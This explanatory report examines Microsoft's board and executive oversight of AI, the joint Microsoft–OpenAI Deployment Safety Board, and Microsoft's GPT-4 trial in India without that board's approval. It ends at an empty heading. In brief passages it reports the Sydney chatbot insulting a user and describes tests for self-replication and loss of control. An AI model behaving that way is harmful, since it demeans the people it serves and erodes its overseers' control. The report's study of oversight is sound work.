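# Microsoft's board-level oversight of AI and the Microsoft–OpenAI Deployment Safety Board

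## Who oversees AI at Microsoft, and what reaches its board of directors?

Microsoft divides oversight of its AI work between managers and directors. The Office of Responsible AI writes the company's internal rules for AI and reviews sensitive cases. The Responsible AI Council, a group of senior executives, oversees how the rest of the company carries out those rules. A committee of the board of directors sits above both, and its remit includes responsible AI. Microsoft also set up a joint Deployment Safety Board (DSB) with OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, to review the most capable models before release.

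Despite its name, the DSB is a review panel for particular models, not a board of directors. Shareholders elect a company's directors to supervise its management, and the directors appoint the chief executive and can dismiss him. Most directors have other jobs and they meet only a few times a year, so they leave the detailed work to committees, small groups of directors who each follow one area and report back. Microsoft's board has four standing committees, and according to Microsoft's *Board Committees* page, only independent directors sit on them, meaning people without ties to the company that would interfere with their judgment. The DSB is not elected and has no authority over either company's chief executive.

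Microsoft and OpenAI have been partners since 2019. Microsoft took an exclusive license to OpenAI's GPT-3 language model in 2020 and announced a $10 billion investment in 2023. GeekWire reported that a Microsoft lawyer went through these milestones in court in May 2026, in Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI, its chief executive Sam Altman, and Microsoft. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, testified in the case that the company had been "taking a massive dependency on OpenAI". That dependency complicates oversight because some of the most capable models in Microsoft's products came from engineers who did not work for Microsoft or answer to its Office of Responsible AI.

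### From the product team to the Council

Oversight begins in the divisions that build AI systems. An undated Microsoft page about AI projects in its own IT department says every division has a corporate vice president and a division lead responsible for this work. Below them is a network of "champions", employees who know the rules and advise their colleagues. A team that wants to build an AI system registers it in an internal tool during the design phase and names the champion who will review it. Some answers on the registration form, such as a plan to publish the tool outside the company, trigger further requirements. Before launch, the system goes through a release assessment, for which the team documents the data the system will use, the harms it might cause and the measures against them. Specialists from the Office of Responsible AI, security and privacy take part when the project involves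 generative AI or a sensitive use.

Champions do this in addition to their regular jobs. In an older training unit, Microsoft describes their role as "informing decision-makers, instead of policing", so they can raise and escalate concerns but have no evident power to block a product.

The Office of Responsible AI dates from 2019. The same training unit gives it four functions:

- setting company-wide rules and defining who is responsible for what;
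- helping staff and customers adopt them;
- reviewing sensitive cases;
- contributing to new laws and standards.

Microsoft's newer *Artificial Intelligence overview* page has five because it lists defining governance structures separately. Natasha Crampton, the Chief Responsible AI Officer, leads the Office and signed the foreword to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026).

Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard turns six broad principles, including fairness and accountability, into rules for its teams. The version described in the overview has 14 goals, each with concrete requirements, and teams record in an impact assessment how they have met them. Microsoft rewrote the Standard between mid-2025 and mid-2026. According to the web summary of Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report*, the new version separates the duties of those who develop an AI system from the duties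 of those who deploy one. It also has a common core of requirements, with additional ones for riskier scenarios.

Sensitive-use review is the closest the Office comes to deciding whether something ships. The criteria date from 2017 and have changed little, according to the *Aether Committee* page on Eric Horvitz's website. A project qualifies if its use or misuse has a significant probability of seriously injuring someone physically or psychologically, affecting a person's legal position or life opportunities (such as credit or a job), or restricting human rights. A review committee then examines the case, compares it with earlier ones and writes guidance for the product team. Between July 2025 and June 2026 the Office supported more than 450 of these reviews, over 30 percent of them about AI agents, and Microsoft carried out nearly 2,500 further reviews of generative AI features and products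 before release. These headline figures measure workload and do not include how many products reviewers stopped or changed, which would be better evidence of the reviewers' power. According to Horvitz's page, sensitive-use reviews have led Microsoft to decline or limit particular customer engagements.

Horvitz, a senior Microsoft researcher, founded the Aether Committee in 2016 with Brad Smith, the company's president. Aether brings together experts in AI, ethics, law and policy. It ran the sensitive-use program until the Office took it over, and in those years it brought the hardest questions to Microsoft's senior leadership team, often with several options and their tradeoffs. Aether now has an advisory role and organizes Laser studies, in which a group from across the company spends weeks or months on one emerging technology and shares the results with senior leadership. One study examined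 a pre-release version of GPT-4, the OpenAI model at the center of the later dispute over the joint review, and gave the product teams guidance months before general release. Microsoft's executives therefore had an internal source of warnings about GPT-4, separate from the DSB.

The Responsible AI Council is the highest body that deals only with this subject. In a 2023 post on a Microsoft blog, Crampton wrote that Smith and Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, chaired it. She said it met regularly and included researchers, engineers and policy staff alongside the business leaders accountable for putting the rules into practice. Microsoft's AI overview, which must date from 2025 or later because it links to a 2025 transparency report, still lists both men as co-leads. The Council's decision-making authority is less clear. Microsoft describes it as a forum that gives guidance and executive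 support. According to the older training unit, the final decision on the "most sensitive, novel, and significant" AI matters rests with the senior leadership team, the top managers around Nadella, including Smith.

### Reporting line or oversight

Microsoft has given two accounts of whom the Office reports to. According to the page about its IT department, the Office "reports into the Microsoft Board of Directors". In her 2023 post, however, Crampton called Smith the person "to whom I report". Microsoft's corporate responsibility page, *Reporting governance and approach*, fits her account, since it describes the leaders of the company's corporate responsibility commitments as reporting directly to Smith, who reports directly to Nadella.

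The difference between a reporting line and periodic oversight is how much control each gives. Whoever is at the top of a reporting line can appoint the person below, set her budget, overrule her and replace her. Under periodic oversight, directors receive reports on a program at intervals, question its managers and may press for changes, but the managers keep control of staff and decisions.

If the Office concludes that a product should not launch and the executive in charge of it disagrees, the dispute goes to Smith under the line that Crampton described, then perhaps to the Council or the senior leadership team, and finally to Nadella. Directors learn of it if one of those executives tells them or if they happen to ask. Crampton could also approach a director on her own, but she would be bypassing her manager. If the Office reported to the board, she could take the dispute to the directors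 without asking any executive, and no executive could remove her for doing so. Heads of internal audit at many large companies have this kind of access to their board's audit committee, for much the same reason.

Crampton's account of the reporting line is very probably the right one. She was writing about her own job, and the corporate responsibility page is consistent with her account. The sentence about the board comes from an article on workflow tools, and it may only mean that the Office's work eventually reaches the directors through their committee. Microsoft could have changed the reporting line after 2023, but its governance page gives no sign of this.

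There is a decent case for having the responsible AI department report to executives rather than only to directors. Nearly 2,500 product reviews a year, or close to fifty a week, produce more disagreements than part-time directors could settle. Crampton argued that a single AI ethics team would not achieve what Microsoft wanted, and that responsible AI had to sit inside the business groups with visible backing from the top. A department under the president also has an ally in senior leadership team meetings. One that answered only to directors might hear about products late from engineers who saw it as an outside inspector.

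The case for a reporting line to the board rests on the few reviews that set a safety team against the company's main commercial interest. In those reviews, every executive above the team has a stake in the launch, and independent directors are the only people inside the company with authority over all of them. The head of the Office could also work for Smith from day to day and have a standing right to meet the directors without him. That would keep most of the advantages of both arrangements, but Microsoft does not mention such a right in its public descriptions of the Office.

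### The board committee

The Environmental, Social, and Public Policy Committee is the board committee that covers AI. Under its charter, as Microsoft quotes it, the committee is responsible for "assisting the Board of Directors in overseeing" policies, programs and related risks in areas including responsible AI, privacy, digital safety, environmental sustainability, antitrust, trade and national security. Microsoft's AI overview describes the committee's role as "oversight and guidance", and on its investor site Microsoft writes that the committee "works with management to review" policies, programs and performance. None of these descriptions includes a power to approve a model or stop a release. The full board could presumably order management to stop a release, since management answers to it, but that would be an extraordinary step, and there is no routine procedure for it.

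Penny Pritzker, a former US commerce secretary, chaired the board committee, according to a list Microsoft drew up before its December 2025 shareholder meeting. John Stanton was a member in fiscal year 2025, according to *John Stanton*, a profile by the financial data service Fintool. The committee met four times that year, half as often as the audit committee. Four meetings on so many subjects leave little time for any single AI product, and a model can go from internal testing to public release between meetings.

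Bishop (2026), in *Microsoft taps Stripe co-founder John Collison for its board*, reported that Hugh Johnston, who chairs the audit committee, and LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman will leave the board in December. The report drew on Microsoft's proxy statement of October 21, 2026, the document a company sends shareholders before its annual meeting.

At Microsoft's December 2025 meeting, investors voted on six shareholder proposals, which are listed in Boardroom Alpha's *Microsoft Corp*. One concerned oversight of how the company uses data for AI, another the ethics of its training data, and a third its AI tools for oil and gas production. A proposal on human rights due diligence, the checks a company makes on whether its business contributes to abuses, won more than 26 percent of the vote, according to Investor Advocates for Social Justice's *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026).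 That is well short of a majority, but enough that a board would normally take notice. The proposal is back on the 2026 ballot and asks Microsoft to assess whether customers, including military ones, misuse its AI and cloud services, but it would not change who approves a model.

Another proposal bears more directly on independence. Reed (2026), in *Satya Nadella Holds Microsoft Ceo Role With Chairman Since June 2021*, reports that a shareholder wants to split the posts of chief executive and board chairman. Nadella has been chief executive since 2014 and chairman since 2021, so the executive at the top of the Office's reporting line also chairs the board that oversees it. The vote will take place at the shareholder meeting, which Microsoft's *Annual Meeting* page lists for December 8, 2026.

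### Who approves Microsoft's own frontier models

Microsoft also trains its own models and has a written approval procedure for its frontier models, meaning those at or near the most capable of their time. In May 2024, Microsoft and fifteen other AI developers made voluntary safety commitments. Microsoft then published its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025), which it replaced a year later with its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026).

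Microsoft first screens its most advanced models with benchmarks of general abilities such as scientific reasoning, planning and software engineering, at several points in training and again before deployment. If a model shows frontier capabilities, testers assess it more deeply, trying to draw out its full abilities in dangerous areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and autonomous work. They rate the risk in each area as low, medium, high or critical. For example, a model rates high on autonomy if it can complete a range of tasks that would take a person several days and correct its own complex errors, or if it can do the vast majority of coding tasks at an expert's level. A model rated high or critical needs further review and safeguards. Testers then assess it again, and its rating must fall to medium or low. Microsoft commits to pausing development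 and deployment if it finds a risk it cannot reduce sufficiently.

Staff then write a recommendation arguing that the remaining risk is low or medium, that the model's added benefits outweigh it, and that the safeguards allow a secure release. The "Executive Officers" responsible for Microsoft's AI governance program, "or their delegates", make the final decision. The framework doesn't name these people. Smith and Scott would be the natural candidates because they lead the Council, but a delegate well below them could sign instead. Crampton's stated role is to review changes to the framework before Microsoft adopts them. She may also decide on releases as a delegate, but the framework doesn't require it.

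The framework mentions directors only in a general provision that places it under internal audit and "board oversight". Directors do not approve individual models, and the framework does not require executives to notify them when a model first rates high or critical. Employees can report concerns anonymously and are promised protection from retaliation, but the framework does not specify that these reports go to the board.

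The 2026 revision kept the approval rule but changed much else. Microsoft added loss of control (a model that people can no longer reliably direct or shut down) and harmful manipulation to its list of dangerous capabilities, but has not yet set risk thresholds for either, so the executives have no written standard for judging them. Microsoft now repeats the deeper assessment when a deployed model's risk profile changes materially, rather than at least every six months as the first version required. The 2025 version covered models that Microsoft expected to reach the frontier, along with any that took more than 10^26 computing operations to pre-train. The current version follows the scope of laws such as the EU AI Act, and adds models, including other companies', that Microsoft retrains with more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. The procedure therefore seems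 to exclude OpenAI models that Microsoft uses largely as delivered, which are the kind the DSB handled.

In September 2026 Microsoft AI, the division that builds the company's own models, released a 37-page draft of a "Humanist AI Code of Conduct", which would guide model development from 2027. According to Revell (2026), in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, the code aims to keep humans in meaningful control of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. For now, Microsoft's February 2026 framework still governs who approves a frontier model.

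### The January 2023 memo

A memo from the Musk trial gives a rare view of what the board heard about OpenAI. Smith sent it to the directors in January 2023, the month Microsoft announced its largest investment in OpenAI. It projected a $92 billion return on a cumulative investment of $13 billion, or about seven times the amount invested. According to GeekWire's account of the testimony, a footnote showed a 20 percent annual increase from 2025, enough to roughly double the return within four years. Nadella confirmed the figures in court and added that the return could just as easily have been zero.

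By that spring at the latest, Smith also co-chaired the Responsible AI Council and managed Crampton. So the executive who made the financial case for OpenAI to the directors was also the main channel through which a warning about OpenAI's models would have reached them. This is a structural conflict of interest, because an executive in that position has a reason to see a safety problem as manageable, and that can affect what he passes on even if he acts in good faith.

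The memo is weak evidence of anything more. A company's president would be expected to brief the board on an investment of that size, and the testimony dealt with the memo's financial projections, so Smith may have discussed safety elsewhere in the memo or at another meeting. The memo also does not show that he withheld information about the trial of a Bing chatbot in India a few weeks earlier, or about anything else. There is an argument for giving one person both jobs, because an executive responsible for both the investment and its risks cannot treat the risks as another department's problem. That argument would be stronger if the directors also regularly received information on AI safety that did not pass through Smith.

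## How was the joint Deployment Safety Board meant to work, and does it still exist?

The Deployment Safety Board (DSB) gave Microsoft and OpenAI a joint say over when a frontier model was ready for users. Little about it is public. The fullest description is a few paragraphs in *Microsoft's AI Safety Policies*, which Microsoft (2023) prepared for the UK AI Safety Summit, an international meeting on the risks of advanced AI. A companion paper, *OpenAI's Approach to Frontier Risk* (OpenAI, 2023), has only a few sentences on the DSB, but they contain the clearest statement of its power.

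Microsoft dates the process to 2021, well before any law required one. Microsoft and OpenAI wrote the rules themselves and could change them, and both acknowledged in their 2023 papers that the process might evolve.

### From threshold to release

The companies jointly defined capability thresholds. A model that crossed them needed a review before its first release or before "downstream deployment", meaning its use in a product such as Microsoft's Bing search engine. According to OpenAI, the DSB dealt only with deployment and had no role in deciding whether to train a model.

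Neither paper defines deployment, so it is unclear whether a trial with a limited group of users counts as deployment and so needs a review first. If it doesn't, a company can let the public use an unreviewed model as long as it calls this a test.

Teams at the two companies then documented how they had mapped, measured and managed the model's risks, terms taken from a framework by the US standards agency NIST. Mapping means working out what could go wrong, measuring means estimating how often it does, and managing means adding safeguards and checking that they work. The teams drew on Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard and on OpenAI's experience of building models. Their evidence included adversarial testing, in which experts try to make a model misbehave, and outside evaluations where the companies thought them appropriate.

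OpenAI's paper describes some of the evidence that existed for GPT-4. Testers found that the model could cut several hours from some research relevant to chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, but that access to it alone was not enough to produce such a weapon. Outside cybersecurity experts found that it could explain some vulnerabilities in short pieces of code but was poor at building attacks that exploited them. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, tested early versions and found them ineffective at copying themselves and gathering resources without human help. OpenAI doesn't say which of these results went to the DSB, though they are the kind of evidence its reviewers would have needed.

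The DSB's review included what Microsoft calls "model capability discovery", a search for what the model can do. During training, language models acquire abilities that their developers did not plan, so a review of only the expected risks could miss the most serious ones. OpenAI added that the DSB explicitly considered alignment, or whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

Microsoft describes this step only as a review, while OpenAI wrote that the DSB "approves decisions by either party" to deploy a model above the threshold. By OpenAI's account, Microsoft needed approval to put such a model in Bing, and OpenAI needed it to release a model it had built itself. OpenAI's account is probably the better guide to how the DSB was supposed to work, since it is more specific and nothing in Microsoft's paper contradicts it.

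Finally, Microsoft ran a separate safety review of the product built on the model, to check whether filters, instructions and limits on use made it safer than the model alone. This review covered only Microsoft's products, so it did not apply to OpenAI's ChatGPT.

Microsoft wrote in October 2023 that the DSB process had covered "several frontier models, including GPT-4", while OpenAI called GPT-4 the "first eligible deployment". Both statements can be true if the DSB reviewed GPT-4 first and other models or new versions of GPT-4 later. Microsoft may also have counted earlier models that went through the process without reaching the threshold. In either case, GPT-4 was the first model that required a joint review, about a year after the procedure was created.

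### Bing Chat and the two layers of testing

Microsoft launched its Bing chatbot, a downstream deployment of OpenAI's GPT-4, in February 2023, a month before OpenAI released the model itself. Under the procedure as the companies later described it, the joint review was due before the February launch at the latest.

Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023) describes tests of both GPT-4 and the Bing chatbot. In late summer 2022, Microsoft and OpenAI began testing GPT-4 without additional safeguards. The testers tried to get harmful responses from the model, looked for ways to misuse it, and recorded its abilities and limits. Before the limited public preview, a second group attacked the chatbot over many rounds, and other testers used it as ordinary customers might.

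Microsoft also built a system to estimate how often the chatbot produced harmful content. Experts wrote templates for conversations that might go wrong, and a program played the user in those conversations with Bing. GPT-4 then labeled the results, following guidelines that Microsoft refined until the model's labels largely agreed with human ones. This let Microsoft test far more conversations than people could read. But Bing also ran on GPT-4, so the grader could have the same blind spots as the product. Comparing the model's labels with human ones reduces that problem, but only for the kinds of conversation that people checked.

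The safeguards included a waiting list, filters on users' questions and the chatbot's answers, and standing instructions to the model. During the preview, Microsoft learned that very long conversations could make Bing repetitive, unhelpful or wrong in tone, and capped the number of exchanges per session. Months of testing had either missed this fault or underestimated it. Microsoft could fairly say that it limited the preview to find such problems while few people had access. But a limited preview uses the public as testers, which is reasonable only if earlier reviews have ruled out severe harm.

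The Bing paper credits the Office of Responsible AI, Microsoft's engineering teams, its research division and Aether with helping to develop the product responsibly, but does not mention the DSB among them. The launch is therefore good evidence that Microsoft tested both the model and the product, but it gives little evidence of what the joint board did in between.

### What the companies have not published

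The two summit papers leave out most of what an outsider would need to judge the DSB, and neither company appears to have published it elsewhere:

- the capability thresholds;
- the members, and how many each company appoints;
- the voting rule, and whether one company's members can block a release;
- minutes or decisions, including the decision on GPT-4;
- the contract or other agreement behind the DSB;
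- what happens if one company goes ahead alone.

Whether the DSB was a joint check depends on its voting rule. If each company had half the votes and approval took a majority, either could stop a release by voting as a bloc. If OpenAI had most of the seats under the same rule, Microsoft's members could only advise. If approval had to be unanimous, one member with doubts could hold up either company's release.

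The missing agreement matters if a company skips the DSB's review. If the review was a contractual duty, that company would be in breach and its partner could demand a remedy, whereas under an informal understanding the partner could only complain. Even a binding contract would be a modest deterrent, because the only company able to enforce it would also have a financial stake in the same model.

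### One board or two

People often refer to the DSB as OpenAI's own. Warren and Trahan, two Democratic members of Congress, wrote to Sam Altman that the India test of GPT-4 took place before "OpenAI's safety board" had approved it. Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026), covering the Musk trial live for The Verge, used the same phrase when they summarized testimony by Helen Toner, one of the directors who dismissed Altman in November 2023.

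These almost certainly refer to the joint board. When OpenAI listed its safety work in October 2023, the DSB was the only body on the list with power to approve a release. OpenAI set up its own Safety Advisory Group that December and a safety committee of its directors the following May, long after the India test and after Toner had left the board. OpenAI's staff may have held their own review before the joint one, but neither summit paper describes one. The shorthand misleadingly implies that a Microsoft team that skipped the review would have been ignoring another company's rule, when Microsoft had helped write it.

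Toner testified that the board's methods became "somewhat less slapdash" over time, which implies that the early reviews were careless. She also compared building AI models to alchemy rather than chemistry. According to Robertson and colleagues, she meant that there is no clear-cut way to test the models for safety, so some of the disorder may have come from the state of the science rather than from the reviewers. Her remark about the board's methods carries some weight because she was a director of OpenAI at the time, but the coverage gives no example or date for it. OpenAI's account is compatible with hers, since it wrote that it had learned "valuable lessons" from the GPT-4 review and would use them to design its next safety framework.

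### The DSB's current status

Neither company appears to have announced that the DSB has ended, but several of their main documents from 2025 and 2026 do not mention it where readers would expect it.

*The next chapter of the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership* (Microsoft, 2025) summarizes the agreement the companies signed in October 2025 and does not mention the board. It covers Microsoft's stake of roughly 27 percent, its rights to OpenAI's technology and OpenAI's purchases of computing power. The only reference to safety is that Microsoft's rights extend to models built after artificial general intelligence (AGI), "with appropriate safety guardrails". An independent panel of experts will verify any claim by OpenAI to have reached AGI, which affects payments and rights, but the panel does not review releases.

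In a joint statement in February 2026, Microsoft (2026) and OpenAI said that these terms had not changed. The companies amended the terms in April. Microsoft's (2026) summary of the changes, *The next phase of the Microsoft-OpenAI partnership*, does not mention a joint safety review either. Microsoft's license is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI can now sell all its products through any cloud provider.

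These short announcements cover commercial terms, so the contracts could contain a safety clause that the announcements don't mention. The change in the business relationship is better evidence. When OpenAI's models reached other companies' customers mainly through Microsoft, joint approval made practical sense. Now a Microsoft veto over a release could also delay a product that Amazon or Google wanted to sell, and OpenAI would have good reason to resist that.

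Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* points to the same conclusion. Its chapter on release decisions describes a "deployment safety" process, which is Microsoft's internal pre-release review, not the joint review with OpenAI, despite the similar name. The process handled more than 1,300 generative AI cases in 2024. Microsoft's reviews that year covered every flagship model it added to its Azure OpenAI Service, through which customers use OpenAI's models.

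The report gives one example of how Microsoft now handles an OpenAI model. Before Microsoft launched a voice feature for its Copilot assistant in October 2024, its sensitive-use team organized tests of both OpenAI's GPT-4o model and the finished feature, with and without additional safeguards. To reduce the risk that the system would imitate a real person's voice, the product team added a check that blocks speech that differs too much from the voices on offer. Microsoft had also tested both the model and the product for Bing, but its account of the Copilot case doesn't mention a joint decision with OpenAI.

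The summary of the 2026 edition also refers to a "central pre-release oversight process" at Microsoft, not a joint one. The DSB has probably lapsed or shrunk to informal consultation. It could still be meeting, though. The companies disclosed very little about it even in 2023, so their silence is weaker evidence than it would be if the board had once published its decisions.

### Who reviews OpenAI's releases now

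OpenAI has built its own review system since late 2023. In the first version of its Preparedness Framework, its policy for the most serious risks, OpenAI created the Safety Advisory Group, made up of staff from across the company. According to The Star's *OpenAI outlines AI safety plan, allowing board to reverse decisions* (2023), the group would review safety reports and send them to executives and directors. Executives would decide whether to release a model, and the directors could reverse their decisions.

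The Safety and Security Committee now does the directors' part of this work. When OpenAI (2024) announced it in May 2024, the committee could only make recommendations, and Altman was a member. That was a weak design because the chief executive was helping to oversee his own decisions. In September, Fortune (2024) reported that the committee would become independent, chaired by Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University. Altman was not on the new list of members, and the committee gained the authority to delay a launch until OpenAI had dealt with safety concerns.

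OpenAI restructured its for-profit business in October 2025, and an agreement with the California Attorney General (2025) put the committee's powers in writing. The committee belongs to OpenAI's nonprofit, which controls the business, and the committee's chair may not sit on the business's board. The committee can halt a release even when the model falls within OpenAI's own risk limits. OpenAI must give the attorney general advance notice of any material change to this authority. As far as anyone outside the companies can tell, the DSB's rules had no such protection.

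OpenAI's 2026 *Frontier Governance Framework*, which shares its name with Microsoft's, keeps both the Safety Advisory Group and the committee. Before a deployment, OpenAI draws on the group's recommendations to record why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. The committee oversees material changes to the framework. The document does not mention the DSB, but this is only weak evidence that the board no longer exists, because the document leaves the details of deployment decisions to the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI still calls the foundation of its approach.

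Formally, the committee is a stronger check than the DSB was. It has named members and an explicit power to stop a release, and a state official must be told of changes to that power. But its members are all directors of OpenAI's nonprofit. Under the joint procedure, Microsoft staff, who had commercial reasons to approve a release but did not work for Altman, also examined a model before OpenAI could release it.

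## Did Microsoft test GPT-4 in India without the joint review?

Microsoft very probably did test GPT-4 in India without the joint review. It denied and then confirmed that it had tried out GPT-4 in Bing with users there in late 2022. The claim that it did so without the DSB's approval comes from former OpenAI employees and from press investigations into OpenAI's leadership. It is less certain whether the rules at the time covered a limited trial and how much Sam Altman knew.

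### A complaint about "Sydney"

On November 23, 2022, a week before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Deepa Gupta, a user in India, complained on Microsoft's support forum about a Microsoft chatbot called Sydney. Mollman (2023), in *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’*, reported that the chatbot turned rude after Gupta compared it to a robot named Sofia. When Gupta threatened to report it, the chatbot allegedly answered that no one would listen and said, "You are irrelevant and doomed." According to Semafor, another user wrote that Microsoft should remove the bot or fix it completely. The customer service agent who replied did not recognize the product and asked whether the post was about Bing.

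Mollman could not confirm that the replies were authentic, but they probably were. The post used the name Sydney about three months before the press made it famous, and the tone of the replies closely resembles what American users saw in February 2023. The post is good evidence that Microsoft had made an ill-behaved chatbot available to the Indian public by November 2022. It doesn't show which model the chatbot ran on, because users couldn't see that.

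Microsoft commented in February 2023, when reporters found the old post. Caitlin Roulston, a communications director, told The Verge that Sydney was the former name of a chat feature built on "earlier models", which Microsoft first tested in India in late 2020. MobileSyrup's *Microsoft has reportedly been testing its Bing AI chatbot “for years”* (2023) reprinted her statement. Futurism's *Sydney is an old code name for a chat feature* gives a vaguer version, in which the testing began "more than a year ago".

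Roulston's statement covers only how the testing began, so it does not rule out that Microsoft later used GPT-4 in India. The model used in late 2020 cannot have been GPT-4, because Microsoft and OpenAI started their safety tests of GPT-4 in late summer 2022. But Microsoft could have added GPT-4 to the existing trial that autumn and kept the codename.

Mikhail Parakhin, who ran Microsoft's advertising and web services, wrote that Sydney had run in several markets for a year with "literally zero negative feedback of this type". If so, a switch to a new model would explain why the insults appeared when they did. But this evidence is weak, because Parakhin later acknowledged that his team had apparently missed some cases. None of the later accounts links Gupta's complaint specifically to GPT-4, so the insults may have come from an older model.

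### Denial and confirmation

The claim about GPT-4 became public in June 2024 through Daniel Kokotajlo, a former researcher in OpenAI's governance division. He had resigned that April because he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly, according to his statement reproduced in the blogger thezvi's *OpenAI #8*. He and other current and former AI company employees had just published an open letter asking for the right to warn the public about risks. According to Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, his one specific complaint about a product in an accompanying New York Times interview was that "some employees believed" Microsoft had put a new version of GPT-4 into Bing before anyone had tested it properly.

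Kokotajlo's claim was cautious: he was passing on what colleagues thought, and his job at OpenAI may not have let him see what Bing was running. Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesman, told the Times that the India tests had not involved GPT-4. In June 2024, readers had reason to prefer Shaw's statement, since he spoke for the company that had run the tests.

Microsoft later confirmed that it had tested GPT-4 on Bing in India, as the Indian outlet Madhyamam reported in *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*. Madhyamam says the confirmation came after an April 2026 New Yorker article, but that is probably too late, since the Wall Street Journal had already reported the test as fact in March 2025.

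The date of the correction affects how badly the denial reflects on Microsoft. A correction within days would suggest that Shaw had received wrong information and that the company fixed the mistake once someone checked, while leaving a false denial uncorrected for nearly two years would be much harder to excuse. Nothing public shows that Shaw knew his answer was wrong, but Microsoft's engineers must have known which model they had used, so the company could have found out before it answered.

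The confirmation is the strongest evidence in this episode because Microsoft had strong reasons not to give it. But as Madhyamam describes it, the confirmation covers only the choice of model. In giving it, Microsoft did not concede that it had needed the DSB's approval or had gone ahead without it.

### The missing approval

Three later accounts address the approval directly. The first is Keach Hagey's March 2025 Wall Street Journal investigation into why OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Altman. According to Windows Central's *Sam Altman's ouster as OpenAI CEO was reportedly a cocktail of deception*, the investigation found that Microsoft released a test of the unreleased GPT-4 in India without approval from the joint safety board.

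In April 2026 Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported the same in the New Yorker. They drew on more than 100 interviews and on internal documents, including memos by OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever and by Dario Amodei, who left OpenAI and now heads Anthropic. According to Madhyamam's summary, Farrow and Marantz also found that OpenAI had advised against the test.

The third account is the sworn testimony of Rosie Campbell, who joined OpenAI in 2021 and worked on its AGI readiness team until 2024. She testified in the Musk trial on May 7, 2026. Shopifreaks' *Former OpenAI employees testify at Musk trial that company prioritized product launches* (2026) reports that she cited Microsoft's deployment of GPT-4 in India, before the DSB had evaluated it, as an example of how OpenAI had moved from research toward products. The decision to deploy was Microsoft's, so the example supports her point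 only if OpenAI tolerated the deployment.

Musk's lawyers chose Campbell as a witness to help their case, but the cross-examination that Piedmont Exedra describes was about whether OpenAI needed Microsoft's computing power, and the report mentions no challenge to her account of India. The trial did not settle the matter, because the jury found that Musk had sued too late, as PBS's *Jury throws out Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* reported.

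These accounts agree, but they are not fully independent. Kokotajlo, Campbell and probably many of the two publications' sources worked at OpenAI in the same years and could have heard the same mistaken rumor from the same few colleagues. That seems unlikely, because the part outsiders most doubted, the use of GPT-4, turned out to be right. The companies could also easily refute the rest by producing a DSB approval dated before the test, and neither is known to have done so.

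### What OpenAI's leaders knew

If OpenAI advised against the test, someone there knew Microsoft was planning it. Yet Madhyamam also reports that OpenAI's leadership did not learn of the test at the time. Both can be true if the advice came from staff who did not hear that Microsoft had gone ahead, or if "leadership" means the directors. The second explanation fits better with the reports about Altman.

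Tasha McCauley, one of OpenAI's independent directors, heard about the test informally after a board meeting. According to Windows Central's summary of the Wall Street Journal's account, an employee told the director, whom the summary does not name. Altman attended the meeting but did not mention the test. Both publications treat his silence as a failure to inform the board, which makes sense only if he knew about the test by then. Neither summary gives the date of the meeting or cites a message or document showing when he found out.

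The blogger thezvi writes in *OpenAI #12* that Altman "allowed" Microsoft to launch the test, which is a stronger claim than the news summaries support. Allowing the test would mean that Altman knew about it beforehand and could have prevented it, but the summaries say only that he kept quiet afterward. He may even have opposed the test, if OpenAI's advice against it reflected his own view.

His silence would be a problem in any of these cases, because directors who did not know that Microsoft had skipped the joint review could not ask Microsoft why, or consider whether the review was working. An employee's remark after a meeting, which reached one director by chance, is a poor substitute for a report from the chief executive. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher who had signed the same open letter as Kokotajlo, told the New Yorker that the incident was "kind of completely ignored".

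### Did a limited trial need approval?

On October 26, 2023, eleven months after Gupta's complaint, Microsoft published the rule that a model needs review before its "first release or downstream deployment." The companies have not published the rules as they stood in late 2022, so the wording may have been different or looser then.

One reasonable defense of Microsoft is that companies that run search engines constantly try new features on a small share of their users, and few people would call each test a release. The DSB could still examine GPT-4 before the public launch in February 2023, and it would have had better evidence if Microsoft had already watched real people use the chatbot. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, made a similar argument to a New York Times columnist who had had a disturbing conversation with Bing. He said that such behavior would be "impossible to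 discover in the lab".

The argument would be more persuasive if Microsoft had learned from the trial, because a field trial is a safety measure only if someone collects the failures and gives them to the people deciding on the launch. Parakhin's team overlooked at least some of the complaints, and the agent on the support forum didn't know what the chatbot was. Users in the United States then ran into the same behavior.

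Microsoft's own wording also counts against the defense. In its October 2023 paper, Microsoft calls the first stage of the Bing launch a "limited release preview" and part of an "incremental release strategy", so it regarded giving a restricted group access as a release. People joined that preview through a waiting list and knew they were trying something new. The users in India, by the New Yorker's account, did not know they were talking to GPT-4, so it would be strange for a review to protect the volunteers and not them.

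The purpose of the review also suggests that the rule covered the trial, since the DSB's search for unexpected abilities is most useful before any member of the public can use the model. On balance, the trial fell within the rule as later published. A lawyer could argue otherwise, but Microsoft does not seem to have done so in public. When the Times asked in 2024, Shaw denied that the model was GPT-4 rather than replying that a small trial did not require approval. This weakly suggests that Microsoft did not expect the argument about the trial's size to satisfy anyone.

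The known harm from the trial was small. Some users received insults, and tests of GPT-4 by OpenAI and outside experts found only limited dangers. Thezvi suggests that Sydney's conversations entered the training data for later models and so may have influenced all of them. That is speculative, and the February launch, covered by the press worldwide, must have put far more of Sydney's conversations online than the little-noticed trial did.

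The precedent matters more than the insults. Microsoft could have been right that GPT-4 was safe enough to test in India, but the companies had created the DSB so that a product team would not make that judgment alone. GPT-4 was also the first model to require the joint review. If a company may skip the review whenever it considers a model harmless, the review will miss any dangerous model that the company has misjudged.

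### The warning about Bing

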